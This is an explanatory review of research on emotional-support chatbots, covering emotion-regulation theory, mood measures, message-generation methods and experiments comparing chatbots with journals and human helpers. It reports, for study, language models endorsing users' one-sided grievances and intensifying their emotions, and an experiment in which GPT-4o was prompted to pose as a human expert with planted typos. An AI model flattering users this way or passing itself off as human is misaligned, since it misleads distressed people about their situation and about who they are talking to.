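# Chatbots that offer emotional support: whether they change mood, and whether believing the partner is human changes the effect

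## What is a supportive-message chatbot, and how is a change in emotion measured?

A supportive-message chatbot is a program that responds to a person's account of something upsetting with short messages meant to make them feel better. A message may comfort the person, offer another way of seeing what happened, or suggest something to do. Some of these programs are mental-health products, but many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) cites surveys in which 66% of people in the UK aged 25 to 34 had taken emotional problems to a chatbot instead of to loved ones, and 20% of Americans aged 18 to 21 had used ChatGPT to manage their emotions. Researchers want to know whether the messages change how people feel, and whether the change depends on believing that a human wrote them.

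### Kinds of system

The simplest design is a scripted menu. Designers write every message in advance, the user taps one of a few buttons, and the program shows the text attached to that button. Woebot, a chatbot built on cognitive behavioural therapy (a treatment that trains people to examine and revise unhelpful thoughts), used mostly prewritten material, with language-processing software to sort what users typed. A template system inserts the user's answers into prewritten sentences, so the same sentence can be used for a cancelled holiday or a failed exam. Designers of menus and templates know in advance everything their users might read, but the messages get repetitive.

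A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes a new reply each time using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text. Designers steer it with written instructions called a prompt. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to help angry employees rethink an incident at work. They capped each reply at 300 characters and asked for filler words and one typo in every five replies, so that the program could pass for a person.

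Embodied agents add a face, a voice or a body, on a screen or in a robot. Their words can come from any of these ways of producing text. The body itself may also influence the effect on users. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reported stronger effects, good and bad, when users met a companion through augmented reality instead of plain text.

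### The process model of emotion regulation

Emotion regulation is any attempt to change which emotion a person has, how strong it is or how long it lasts. The usual model comes from the Stanford psychologist James Gross, whose *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation* (1998) described emotion as a sequence. A person is in a situation, attends to some part of it and gives that part a meaning, which sets off feelings, bodily changes and urges to act. Regulation can occur at five points in this sequence. For example, someone might have a meeting tomorrow with a manager who finds fault with everything.

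| Family | What the person can do alone | What a supportive message can do |
|---|---|---|
| Situation selection | Stay away and send a colleague | Suggest asking a colleague to go |
| Situation modification | Turn the meeting into a phone call | Suggest the call and help to word the request |
| Attention | Watch the notes, not the manager's face | Move the conversation to another subject for a while |
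| Cognitive change | Decide that the criticism concerns the draft, not its author | Offer that interpretation |
| Response modulation | Breathe slowly until the heart settles | Propose the breathing, or say that the dread makes sense |

Reappraisal, which means changing an emotion by reinterpreting the situation, is the best-studied kind of cognitive change. Gross acknowledged that the model's families can be hard to separate, since moving a meeting to the telephone arguably creates a new situation, and that people often use several families at once. In the 1998 version, he also made no claim about which family works best.

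Gross (1998) reserved "emotion regulation" for what people do to their own emotions, because influencing someone else's may involve quite different motives and processes. The field has since broadened the term, and McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, define it as attempts to influence emotions "in ourselves or others".

Regulating another person's emotions still differs from regulating one's own. Nozaki and Mikolajczak (2019), in *Extrinsic Emotion Regulation*, divide a helper's task into stages: identify the emotion and decide whether it needs changing, select a strategy, carry it out, then monitor the result and switch strategies or stop. The stages come from the model of self-regulation, but a second person complicates each one. A helper may misread the other's emotion, choose a strategy that doesn't suit the other's personality, or give up after one failed attempt for fear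 of harming the relationship. A helper must also act, because just thinking of a kinder interpretation doesn't help the other person. In their example, a partner takes an anxious writer for a walk before discussing the deadline. A text chatbot can only recommend the walk.

Another party can also offer validation, which means telling people that their feeling is understood and makes sense, without trying to change it. In *Effectiveness of Extrinsic Emotion Regulation Strategies in Text-Based Online Communication*, Nozaki and Mikolajczak classify validation under response modulation, as part of what they call empathic responding, and suggest that it has no counterpart in self-regulation. The category is a little awkward for a message that isn't meant to change the feeling, but any relief validation brings does come after the emotion has formed.

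### Valence, arousal and the instruments

Psychologists commonly describe a feeling on two dimensions, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how activated or calm the person is). Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but *The Chieti Affective Action Videos database*, a set of film clips for emotion research, associates anger with high bodily activation and sadness with low activation.

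The self-assessment manikin measures valence (pleasure) and arousal with rows of cartoon figures. The valence figures run from a frown to a smile and the arousal figures from sleepy to wide awake, usually with nine possible answers. A third row measures dominance, or feeling in control. Bradley and Lang (1994), in *Measuring emotion*, found that the manikin's three ratings agreed closely on pleasure and arousal with an older questionnaire that needed 18. Betella and Verschure (2016), in *The Affective Slider*, built a replacement from two on-screen sliders, partly because their participants kept asking what the figures meant. Across 1,178 photographs, average slider and manikin ratings correlated at about 0.85 for both dimensions. *Impact of different cover letter information and incentives on Veterans’ emotional responses*, a trial that printed the manikins at the start and end of a questionnaire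 about military trauma, noted that nobody had established how many points amount to a clinically important change.

In the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), people rate words from 1 to 5 according to how they feel right now or over a longer period. Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988), in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*, chose ten words for positive affect, such as "excited" and "proud", and ten for negative affect, such as "hostile" and "nervous", so each scale runs from 10 to 50. Students rating the present moment averaged only 14.8 on negative affect. Because that average could fall by less than five points, an experimenter who wants to detect relief has to start with people who are upset.

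The names of the two scales are misleading. "Positive affect" here means a pleasant, activated state, and "negative affect" means an unpleasant, activated one (LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams, 2024, *There is no happiness in positive affect*). Neither scale includes the words "happy", "sad" or "calm".

Many experiments ask a single question about stress or anger. Li and Shih asked participants to rate how angry they felt about the incident from 1 to 7. A single item is quick and clear, but it doesn't measure other emotions. Heart rate doesn't require participants to put their feelings into words, but it tracks arousal much better than valence because it can rise with both delight and rage. Betella and Verschure add that bodily signals are prone to interference, especially outside the laboratory, so researchers usually pair them with self-reports. The two kinds of measure can also give different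 results. In studies that Gross reviewed, for example, reappraisal did not always reduce bodily responses to extremely disgusting films.

The choice of instrument matters, as an invented example shows. Two people rate how pleasant and how activated they feel before and after a supportive conversation, using scales from 1 to 9, where 9 is most pleasant or most activated.

| Invented scores | Valence before | Valence after | Arousal before | Arousal after |
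|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry person | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Sad person | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Both people's valence rises by two points. The angry person's arousal falls by two points and the sad person's rises by two, so their average arousal is 5 before and after. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the conversation had no effect on arousal.

On PANAS, the same two people would differ in another way. LaRowe and colleagues describe its scales as lying at 45 degrees to valence and arousal. If v and a are the changes in valence and arousal, positive affect changes by (a + v)/√2 and negative affect by (a − v)/√2. For the angry person, v is +2 and a is −2, so positive affect does not change and negative affect falls by 2.8. For the sad person, both are +2, so positive affect rises by 2.8 and negative affect does not change. Real questionnaires follow this geometry only roughly,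 but a study of sad people that reports only negative affect could miss an improvement that its participants would readily describe.

### Why a fall in distress needs a control group

People tend to open a support app when they feel unusually bad, and unusual states tend not to last, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean. Barnett and colleagues (2005) explain in *Regression to the mean* that an unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. They add that the effect is larger when there is more measurement error and when researchers follow up only people whose first score passed some threshold.

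In Watson and colleagues' student sample, momentary negative affect correlated at 0.45 with the same measure eight weeks later. The expected second score is the group average plus the correlation times the first score's distance from that average. A student who scored 26 on a bad day, 11.2 points above the average of 14.8, should therefore score about 14.8 + 0.45 × 11.2, or 19.8, two months later, a fall of about six points without any support. Two scores taken within a ten-minute experiment will correlate more strongly, so this kind of fall will be smaller, but an emotion that someone has just stirred up by recalling a grievance also fades by itself.

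Random assignment deals with both problems. *The mean side of the force* (2022) gives the example of a trial that admits only patients with high blood pressure, whose readings will drop somewhat even without treatment. If researchers assign the treatment at random, the untreated patients' readings should drop for the same reasons, and the researchers can compare the two drops. These background improvements can be large. *Not just spontaneous remission* cites a meta-analysis of 37 clinical trials that attributed 35% of the improvement in depression to spontaneous recovery and another 24% to placebo effects.

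Kirsch, in *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*, distinguishes "response", the whole change from before to after treatment, from "effect", the part that the treatment caused. In a chatbot study, a comparison group that only waits controls for emotions fading over time and for regression to the mean. A group that chats with the same program about something neutral also controls for novelty and the pleasure of getting an answer. Li and Shih gave all their participants a reappraisal conversation, so their design can compare versions of the conversation but cannot measure how much of the overall fall in anger the conversation caused.

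Studies use different scales, so researchers convert the difference between groups into an effect size. The usual one is d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distress falls by 1.2 points after support and by 0.8 after neutral chat, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Then d is 0.4/1.6, or 0.25, a small effect. Dividing the full 1.2-point fall by 1.6 would give 0.75, which is nearly large, because it ignores the fall after neutral chat. Some papers report g, which is d with a slight downward correction for small samples.

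### Mood change and message ratings

Mood change is the difference between a person's emotion before and after receiving support. A message rating measures how empathic, expert or helpful the person found the message or the partner. People can rate a message as warm without any change in their mood.

He, Bolger and Ochsner, in *What we believe about supporting others in distress*, distinguish emotional outcomes, such as feeling less sad, from social ones, such as feeling closer to the helper. Li and Shih asked participants about their anger before and after the conversation, and about the partner's empathy and expertise only afterwards. They also asked how well the interaction had helped participants regulate their anger. This last question is a message rating rather than a measure of mood, because respondents have to recall their earlier state and then judge how much of any change was due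 to the conversation.

Sometimes people other than those in distress do the rating. In the first of Nozaki and Mikolajczak's two experiments on text-based support, twelve research assistants read letters to fictional pen pals and imagined how they would feel on receiving them. Such judgements are easy to gather and useful for comparing wordings, but they cannot show that anyone's mood improved.

### Separating the words from the belief about who wrote them

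A conversation with a known chatbot differs from one with a human in both the words and the recipient's belief about where they came from. The actual source is who or what wrote the message, and the believed source is who or what the recipient thinks wrote it. Li and Shih kept the actual source constant and varied the believed one. GPT-4o wrote every reply, while participants read that their partner was either an AI chatbot or "Emily Carter", an expert with a fabricated LinkedIn profile. Under each label, they also had GPT-4o add validation for some participants and not others, so a fair test of belief compares groups for which GPT-4o had the same validation instructions. The University of Manchester team varied the actual source, giving people messages from humans or language models without saying which.

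A two-by-two design varies both who wrote the message and who the recipient is told wrote it. Some recipients therefore read a human's message labeled as a chatbot's, and others read a chatbot's message labeled as a human's. Here are four invented averages, each showing how far distress fell on a ten-point scale.

| Invented averages | Told "human" | Told "AI" | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wrote it | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
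| Machine wrote it | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Column average | 2.3 | 1.7 | |

The main effect of actual source is the difference between the row averages, 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4 points in favour of the machine's messages. The main effect of believed source is the difference between the column averages, 2.3 − 1.7 = 0.6 points in favour of believing the sender is human. Dividing by the standard deviation of 2 gives effect sizes of 0.2 and 0.3. The AI label also lowers the average more for the machine's messages (0.8 points) than for the human ones (0.4 points). When the effect of one factor depends on the other like this, statisticians call it an interaction.

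When both partners are labeled truthfully, the human scores higher than the machine, 2.0 to 1.8, even though the machine wrote the better messages. A study with only those two groups could not show that the machine's messages were better, which is why researchers use false labels.

Participants do not always believe the label, however. Li and Shih excluded 87 people who had read that their partner was human and did not believe it, but they did not exclude anyone for disbelieving that their partner was an AI. The people left in the human-label groups may therefore be more trusting than those in the AI-label groups, and random assignment no longer rules that out.

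## How does a chatbot build a message that reappraises or changes a situation?

To write a supportive message, a chatbot has to work out what is upsetting the user, choose a kind of help and put it into words. Older systems did this in separate steps that anyone could inspect. A language model can do it all while writing one reply. The two approaches can be compared using an invented message from a user: "They've put me on the late shift again on Thursday, so I'll miss my daughter's school play. I'm a terrible mother."

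### The Amsterdam message generator

*An Empathic Agent that Alleviates Stress by Providing Support via Social Media* (Medeiros and Bosse, 2017) describes a chatbot for the messaging app Telegram, built at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam to act as a friend rather than a specialist. The chatbot treats every message it receives as an account of something stressful.

The program first looks for keywords, using a separate list for each type of problem. If "shift" is on the work list, the program classifies the mother's problem as a work problem and makes no further use of what she wrote about her daughter or blaming herself.

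Next, the program chooses a strategy at random, using weights from an earlier survey in which 230 people described their experiences of support online. The strategies are four of the families in Gross's process model, plus general emotional support.

| Type of problem | Cognitive change | Situation modification | General emotional support | Attention | Situation selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
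| Relationship | 21% | 18% | 29% | 18% | 14% |
| Work | 44% | 22% | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| Death | 27% | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Money | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Disease | 56% | 11% | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Exams | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The mother therefore has a 44% chance of getting a new interpretation and a 22% chance of getting a practical suggestion. If she sent the same words again, she might get a different kind of help.

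Finally, the program fills in a template, such as "This seems to be a difficult [XXX] situation indeed!" In this case, it would replace [XXX] with "work".

In early tests the bot classified over 80% of messages correctly. The weights are less reliable. They are based on what helpers did, which may not be what worked, and some seem to come from very few cases. Nine replies would be enough to produce the disease row, and four would be enough for the exams row.

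To get better weights, Medeiros and Bosse (2018), in *Towards an Online Emotional Support Agent*, collected about 10,000 tweets (misprinted as "10.00" in the abstract) that contained the bot's keywords and either a sad face or the tag #stressed. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, then sorted the tweets by type of problem. One group of workers answered the tweets by choosing from five ready-made replies, one for each strategy, and another group wrote their own replies.

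In both experiments, the strategies people used varied with the type of problem by more than chance would explain. General emotional support was most common, along with cognitive change for work and school. This seems to conflict with the survey, where three-quarters of the support for exams consisted of changing the situation. The survey's tiny exam sample may explain the difference. It may also matter that the workers were answering strangers. A friend might know that the student could ask for an extension, but a stranger reading a tweet such as "I just need money :(" has very little information. Nobody asked the people who posted the tweets whether any of the replies would have helped.

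The group kept the three steps as it developed the bot. *Testing the Acceptability of Social Support Agents in Online Communities* (Medeiros and Bosse, 2017) reports a pilot with 33 people that found hints that users preferred matched messages to random ones. Medeiros and Bosse (2018) moved the bot to IBM's language services and Facebook Messenger, as described in *An intelligent conversational bot to help users cope with stress online*. *Can a Chatbot Comfort Humans?* (2022) reports a three-day experiment that measured users' stress.

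### Do different stressors need different messages?

Helpers may like to give support that recipients don't like. Kindness, Masthoff and Mellish (2017), in *Designing emotional support messages tailored to stressors*, asked people to take the roles of both helper and recipient. The scenarios were about community first responders, volunteers with limited medical training who look after a patient until the ambulance arrives. Each of the seven scenarios had one stressor: time pressure, mental demand, physical demand, emotional demand, frustration, interruption or isolation.

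Twenty people wrote 420 supportive statements for these scenarios. The researchers cut them to 85 distinct statements, and another 40 people sorted these into five categories: praise, reassurance, emotional reflection ("I know this is hard"), emotional advice ("Stay positive") and directed action ("Take your time"). Emotional reflection is close to validation.

A hundred people then composed messages from the 20 statements that best represented the categories. They adapted their messages to the stressor, choosing mostly emotional reflection for frustration, and directed action for time pressure and mental demand. The researchers turned these patterns into rules for generating messages and asked another hundred people to imagine being the first responder and rate the results from 1 to 9. For time pressure, "Be efficient" scored 3.8 for effectiveness. Adding "You are doing a great job" before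 it raised the score only to 4.9.

In the last study, a hundred people rated the best message for each stressor in all seven scenarios. "I know this is hard but you are doing a great job" ranked first or tied for first in every scenario, though the researchers had designed it for physical demand.

That casts some doubt on the Amsterdam method, which is based on what helpers do and on the assumption that each kind of trouble needs its own mixture. But the raters were only imagining their stress. Directed action is also a poor stand-in for situation modification here. The researchers had removed concrete help, such as "Call 911", at the start, and telling a hurried volunteer to be efficient doesn't reduce the time pressure.

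### Reappraisal by written guidance

Classifying the stressor, even perfectly, doesn't capture how the person interprets it. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided*, give the example of two people after a breakup. Andy thinks it was his fault and feels guilty, while Betty thinks her partner treated her unfairly and feels angry. Psychologists call these judgements appraisals, and a reappraisal that suits Andy would not address Betty's problem.

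Their method, RESORT, uses six of the 47 appraisal dimensions identified in an earlier meta-analysis. The right-hand column below applies each to the mother on the late shift.

| Dimension | What the model looks for | A possible reappraisal |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Does she think she caused this? | Somebody else wrote the rota |
| Coping with the problem | Does she think she can handle the consequences? | She could ask a colleague or the manager for help |
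| Attention | Does she think it needs more of her attention? | Once she has asked about a swap, it can wait until morning |
| Coping with the emotion | Does she think she can bear the feeling? | She can be sad on Thursday and still enjoy hearing about the play |
| Control | Does she think she can control what happens? | She may not control the rota, but she can plan something for Friday |
| Values | Does the situation fit what she believes in? | Working that evening doesn't mean that her daughter comes second |

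For each dimension, psychologists wrote guidance on how to help someone see the situation differently. No further training of the model is needed, because the guidance simply goes into the prompt. In the paper's notation,

r_d = M(P ⊕ p_reappraise ⊕ C_d)

where P is the user's post, p_reappraise is the request for a reappraisal, C_d is the guidance for dimension d, ⊕ joins texts end to end, M is the model and r_d is its reply. This produces a separate reply for each dimension. In an iterative version, the prompt also contains the previous reply and a request to revise it in line with the next piece of guidance:

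r_d = M(P ⊕ r_(d−1) ⊕ C_d ⊕ p_refine)

After six rounds, the reply should cover every dimension that matters. As an optional first step, the model rates the user's appraisal on the dimension and explains the rating. This assessment becomes part of the prompt.

Four psychologists with master's or doctoral degrees evaluated 184 model replies to Reddit posts about anxiety, anger, parenting and COVID-19, without any information from the people who had posted. They also rated human replies, which were mixed in with the model replies.

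| Reply | Fit with the guidance (1–10) | Empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Most upvoted Reddit comments | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| A psychology doctoral student | 5.79 | 3.79 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simple request to reappraise | 3.88 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, iterative, with guidance and appraisal ratings | 8.31 | 4.25 |

The scores in the first column favor the guided model because they measure how well a reply follows instructions that were in the model's prompt but that the Reddit commenters had never seen. Empathy scores are a fairer comparison, and they show a much smaller lead for the guided model over the doctoral student. The psychologists also judged 39% of the Reddit comments harmful, compared with about 2% of the model replies.

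In the iterative version, rating the appraisal first raised GPT-4 Turbo's fit with the guidance from 7.81 to 8.31 but lowered that of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 7.43 to 5.71. Later work has addressed both appraisal and reappraisal. *CAREBench* (2026) is a benchmark for reasoning about a person's appraisals, and *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) is a feasibility study that tested reappraisal with users.

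### What language models write by default

RESORT's models are now several generations old, and newer ones offer reappraisals without pages of guidance. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, 2026) broke replies to Reddit posts into ten tactics, including validation, paraphrase, advice, information, reappraisal and questions, and then looked at the order of the tactics.

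Most model replies followed one pattern. They opened by paraphrasing the user's problem and validating the feeling, sometimes after an "I'm so sorry to hear that". Then they alternated between advice or information and stretches of validation, encouragement or reappraisal. The researchers wrote the opening of this template as a search pattern:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

Each letter stands for a tactic: X for an expression of the helper's own emotion, P for paraphrase, V for validation, E for encouragement, A for advice and I for information. A question mark makes an element optional, and a plus sign allows any sequence of the tactics in the brackets.

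The full template matched 83 to 90% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. It matched 60 to 83% of replies from their successors GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 to posts that were not used to find the pattern. It also matched 40% of replies from paid writers with a background in psychology and 6% of popular Reddit comments. In a typical reply, GPT-4 Turbo answers someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. It expresses sympathy and calls the passion understandable, then gives six numbered suggestions, ranging from time limits to professional help.

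The replies seldom contained questions. In the first study, between 1 and 11% of each of the three models' replies included one. Scholich, in *Can a chatbot be your therapist?*, similarly describes chatbots in a Stanford comparison with human therapists as reassuring but directive. A reply that validates, advises and reappraises at once probably contains something useful, but the user has to pick it out from the rest.

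Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, used a more recent model, GPT-5.6, to write three replies to each of 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. One prompt gave the model no role, one cast it as a close friend, and one cast it as a licensed therapist. Two other language models checked every reply for nine behaviours and rated the strength of each behaviour they found from 1 to 4.

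Statistical analysis sorted the behaviours into three groups. "Soothe" covers validating the feeling, calming it and affirming the user's worth. "Reframe" covers offering another interpretation, explaining why such reactions are normal and gently questioning the user's moral view. "Endorse" covers agreeing with the user's account of what caused the trouble, agreeing with their judgement of other people and intensifying the emotion. Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80 to 93% of replies, each reframing behaviour in 68 to 85% and each endorsing behaviour in 19 to 40%.

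Giving the model a two-sentence role, as either a therapist or a friend, changed the mix of support in its replies. Both roles increased soothing. Compared with replies written without a role, the therapist replies reframed more, by 0.22 standard deviations, and endorsed less, by 0.10. The friend replies endorsed more, by 0.21, and reframed slightly less, by 0.08. Medeiros and Bosse wanted an artificial friend, and with a modern model that role would affect the substance of the help as well as its tone.

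The nine behaviours don't include practical advice, so these scores don't measure how often GPT-5.6 suggested changing the situation. The closest evidence is from Gueorguieva and colleagues, who found advice in 89 to 99% of replies from the older set of models and 55 to 81% of replies from the newer set.

### Three messages for the late shift

The mother on the late shift could receive any of these messages.

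| Kind | Message | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reappraisal | "You didn't choose this shift. Missing one play because of work doesn't make you a terrible mother, and you obviously care about being there." | What she blames herself for, and whether the kinder account is true |
| Situation modification | "Could anyone swap Thursday with you? I can help you write a two-line message to ask. If not, is there a dress rehearsal you could go to?" | Whether the shift can change, who decides, how much time is left and what asking might cost her |
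| Validation | "You wanted to be there and now you can't. It makes sense that this hurts." | Which feeling she has, and what it is about |

The reappraisal needs the most care with facts. She wrote "again", so she may have missed several events, and "one play" would then sound like a reproach. She may also have volunteered for the shift because she needs the money. If so, "You didn't choose this shift" is false, and a better message would say that earning money for her daughter is also a way of looking after her.

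The practical message depends more on her workplace than on her feelings. A swap might take one text to a colleague, but it might be a bad idea if she is on probation and has already asked for two favours this month.

The validating message is the one a chatbot can safely send with the fewest facts, but it can still misread her feelings. She could be sad about the play, ashamed of herself or furious with whoever writes the rota, and "this hurts" is a poor fit for fury. The message also has to acknowledge her feeling without agreeing that she is a terrible mother.

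The chatbot could settle much of this by asking, "Is there any chance of changing the shift?" If she says yes, it should give the practical message early. If she has already tried to change it, suggesting that again will only show that the chatbot has nothing better to offer.

### How the messages go wrong

The most serious mistake is to reframe a problem that somebody should fix. If a colleague would gladly swap, a message that persuades the mother to mind less may leave her at work on Thursday needlessly. This is worse when an employer is withholding wages or a partner is violent, because a more forgiving interpretation could keep the person in danger. The Amsterdam bot cannot distinguish withheld wages from a dull week at the office if both trigger the work keywords, and for work its weights favour reinterpretation over practical change by two to one. RESORT offers more protection because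 its guidance on control directs people towards what they can influence, and its guidance on coping encourages them to use whatever help they have. But a RESORT reply that addresses only responsibility could still ease the mother's guilt without mentioning the swap.

A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and offer a fix where none exists. Using the survey weights, the Amsterdam bot would answer one in five messages about a death by suggesting a change to the situation. Some of these suggestions would be sensible, such as taking a week off, but the bot can't tell whether the user is asking about funeral leave or missing their father.

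The psychologists in Zhan and colleagues' study also marked replies down for making vague suggestions and for not giving steps the person could take. They gave low empathy scores to replies that were blunt or skipped over the person's feelings. They also found models assuming things that the post had not mentioned. This is a particular risk in reappraisal, where the whole message can depend on an invented fact, such as "You've always been there for her."

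Validation can become agreement. "It makes sense that you're angry" acknowledges a feeling, while "Your manager is doing this to punish you" adopts a theory about someone the chatbot knows only from one side. Chi and colleagues point out that agreement is sometimes right, because some users have suffered an injustice. But readers often don't notice it. When 94 American adults checked replies for the same nine behaviours, a majority identified only 18 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Even the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement. The adults rated the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, so a developer who relied on such ratings would have little reason to prefer the version that endorsed less.

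## Do people feel better after talking to a supportive chatbot?

People usually report feeling a little better after talking to a supportive chatbot, at least for the next few minutes. How much of that improvement is due to the chatbot depends on what they would have done otherwise. Researchers have compared it with filling in a form, writing in a journal and reading messages from other people. Most of the participants were students or paid online volunteers, not patients.

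### Compared with filling in a form

An early experiment tested Rose, a scripted chatbot with an animated face and a synthetic voice. In *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion*, de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas (2020) first made 128 people in a London laboratory feel left out. Each participant wrote a profile for what looked like a small social network, then saw it alongside the profiles of six other students, all invented. A script gave the invented profiles about four "likes" each and the participant's profile one.

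The snub had the intended effect, but it was mild. On a short version of PANAS scored from 5 to 25, positive affect fell from 16.8 to 14.0 and negative affect rose from 6.9 to 8.3. But 27% of participants said they did not feel excluded at all, and 56% felt only slightly excluded.

Half of the participants then discussed the experience with Rose, mostly by choosing answers from menus, while the other half answered the same eight questions on a form. Rose's opening lines said it was an artificial intelligence and included a joke about being able to sing and dance. When participants thought that nobody had liked their profile, Rose apologized and suggested that the others had surely been distracted, which is a small reappraisal. The form only displayed "Thank you for letting us know." Because both groups could report what had happened, the chance to report it cannot explain a difference between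 them.

Everyone then rated how they felt at that moment, from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). The average was 3.77 after Rose and 3.45 after the form, a d of 0.37. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.02 to 0.72, so the true effect could be close to nothing or fairly large. Both averages were below the midpoint of 4, so on average participants still felt slightly bad after talking to Rose.

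This measures people's mood rather than their opinion of Rose. But the researchers had switched scales to keep people from noticing that they were answering the same questions again, so they could not calculate how much of the lost mood came back. Random assignment still makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't show which part of Rose helped, since Rose had sympathy, a face, a voice, jokes and novelty, and the form had none of these. De Gennaro and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which the control group talks to a chatbot with no comforting lines, and they expect a smaller effect.

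### Compared with writing in a journal

Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *AI as your ally*, tested whether a chatbot's reply adds anything to the effect of writing about a bad day. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. Each of 150 university students in Singapore took part in two sessions a week apart, in random order. In one session they spent ten minutes writing about a recent irritation in a Word document, and in the other they told a chatbot about one as if texting a friend. Comparing each student's two sessions removes the influence of lasting differences between students, such as a short temper.

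The students reported less anger, frustration and fear after the chatbot than after the journal. Dolan (2024) reported in *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* that low-arousal feelings such as sadness did not differ significantly. Perceived stress did not differ significantly either, according to Singapore Management University. The chatbot also did not make students feel less lonely or better supported by other people.

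Participants completed these mood measures only after each session. The experiment also had no neutral activity for comparison, so the chatbot may have reduced people's anger or the journal may have prolonged it. Writing alone about a grievance for ten minutes could keep anger going, while a chatbot's replies might interrupt it. Which explanation is right doesn't matter to somebody choosing between a chatbot and a notebook, but it does to somebody choosing between a chatbot and a walk.

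The sadness result may be due more to the instructions than to the chatbot. People asked to think of a recent irritation will mostly choose something that made them angry, so they may have had little sadness to relieve. Dolan also raises this possibility. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who turn to a chatbot after a bereavement.

A longer trial supports the loneliness result. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. Hu (2026), in *Emotional Support through AI*, found less loneliness after people vented to an AI, but that experiment had no journal group. Hu told Dolan that users in the 2025 study ultimately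 knew they were talking to something inanimate, which may have limited their sense of connection. The study could not test this idea because nobody in it believed otherwise.

### Compared with messages from people

Comparing a chatbot with another person is a harder test than comparing it with a blank document. Research led by the University of Manchester and published in *Emotion* in 2026 made this comparison in five studies with 1,233 participants. People, ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote messages responding to everyday scenarios, such as losing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. Newer models have since replaced all three chatbots. The researchers did not tell recipients who had written the messages.

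In situations involving anger or fear, recipients found the models' messages more supportive than the human ones and felt more positive after reading them, for example calmer or happier. In sad situations, both kinds of message worked equally well. The research measured mood as well as message ratings, but only people's immediate reactions.

Only some of the 1,233 participants provided evidence about mood. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, a preprint that is apparently an earlier version with four studies, reports greater emotional improvement after AI messages in a study with 309 participants. Another study, with 279 participants, examined what the messages contained. The remaining two, with 196 and 188 participants, examined why the models had an advantage.

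Neither the Manchester research nor the journaling experiment found that AI relieved sadness better than the alternative. In the journaling experiment, Hu and colleagues found that a chatbot did no better than writing in a document, so possibly neither relieved any sadness. In the Manchester research, the models did as well as people, whose messages may have helped a good deal. That research didn't include a group that received no message, so we can't tell how much the messages helped.

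Many recipients correctly guessed which messages came from an AI. In the studies where the AI messages scored higher for support, the university reports that these recipients benefited no less than those who guessed wrong. That is encouraging for services that tell users they are talking to an AI, but people who spot an AI may differ from those who don't, and guessing leaves people less certain than being told.

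The human writers also lacked most of a friend's advantages, because they were answering a scenario and could not draw on years of knowing the person or keep them company. Sarah Walker, a co-author from Durham University, says of friends who suggest a walk: "We don't just suggest the walk, we go on it."

The gap between AI and human messages looks much larger in a study of verbal harassment, but the researchers measured only how people rated the messages. For *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) collected 3,652 replies that four language models, 604 lay people and 216 mental-health professionals wrote to abusive online comments. They then asked 431 other people to imagine that a stranger had sent them one of the comments, which ranged from "You are a loser" to wishes for their death. Each person read one reply from GPT-4o, one from a lay person and one from a professional,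 and rated all three from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | GPT-4o | Professionals | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.43 | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| Ability to cope | 5.45 | 3.83 | 3.96 |
| Well-being | 5.43 | 3.99 | 4.43 |

GPT-4o's advantage ranged from d = 0.66 to d = 1.15. When participants saw the three replies side by side, 68% preferred GPT-4o's overall, and 81% preferred it for the severe comments.

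Even the well-being score is a rating of the message. Its items include "The response makes me more relaxed", and nobody rated their feelings before reading. The coping score favours messages that suggest what to do, because one of its items is "This response helps me to make a plan of action and follow it". The language models' replies contained 5.6 suggestions on average, compared with 1.3 in the human replies, and this difference may partly explain the high coping scores. Adjusting for length did not change the results, but a short reply can still contain several suggestions.

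The results were similar among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment. Bergner and colleagues conclude that the effects are not limited to hypothetical evaluations. But these participants were also rating replies to an imagined incident, though their experience may have helped them imagine it.

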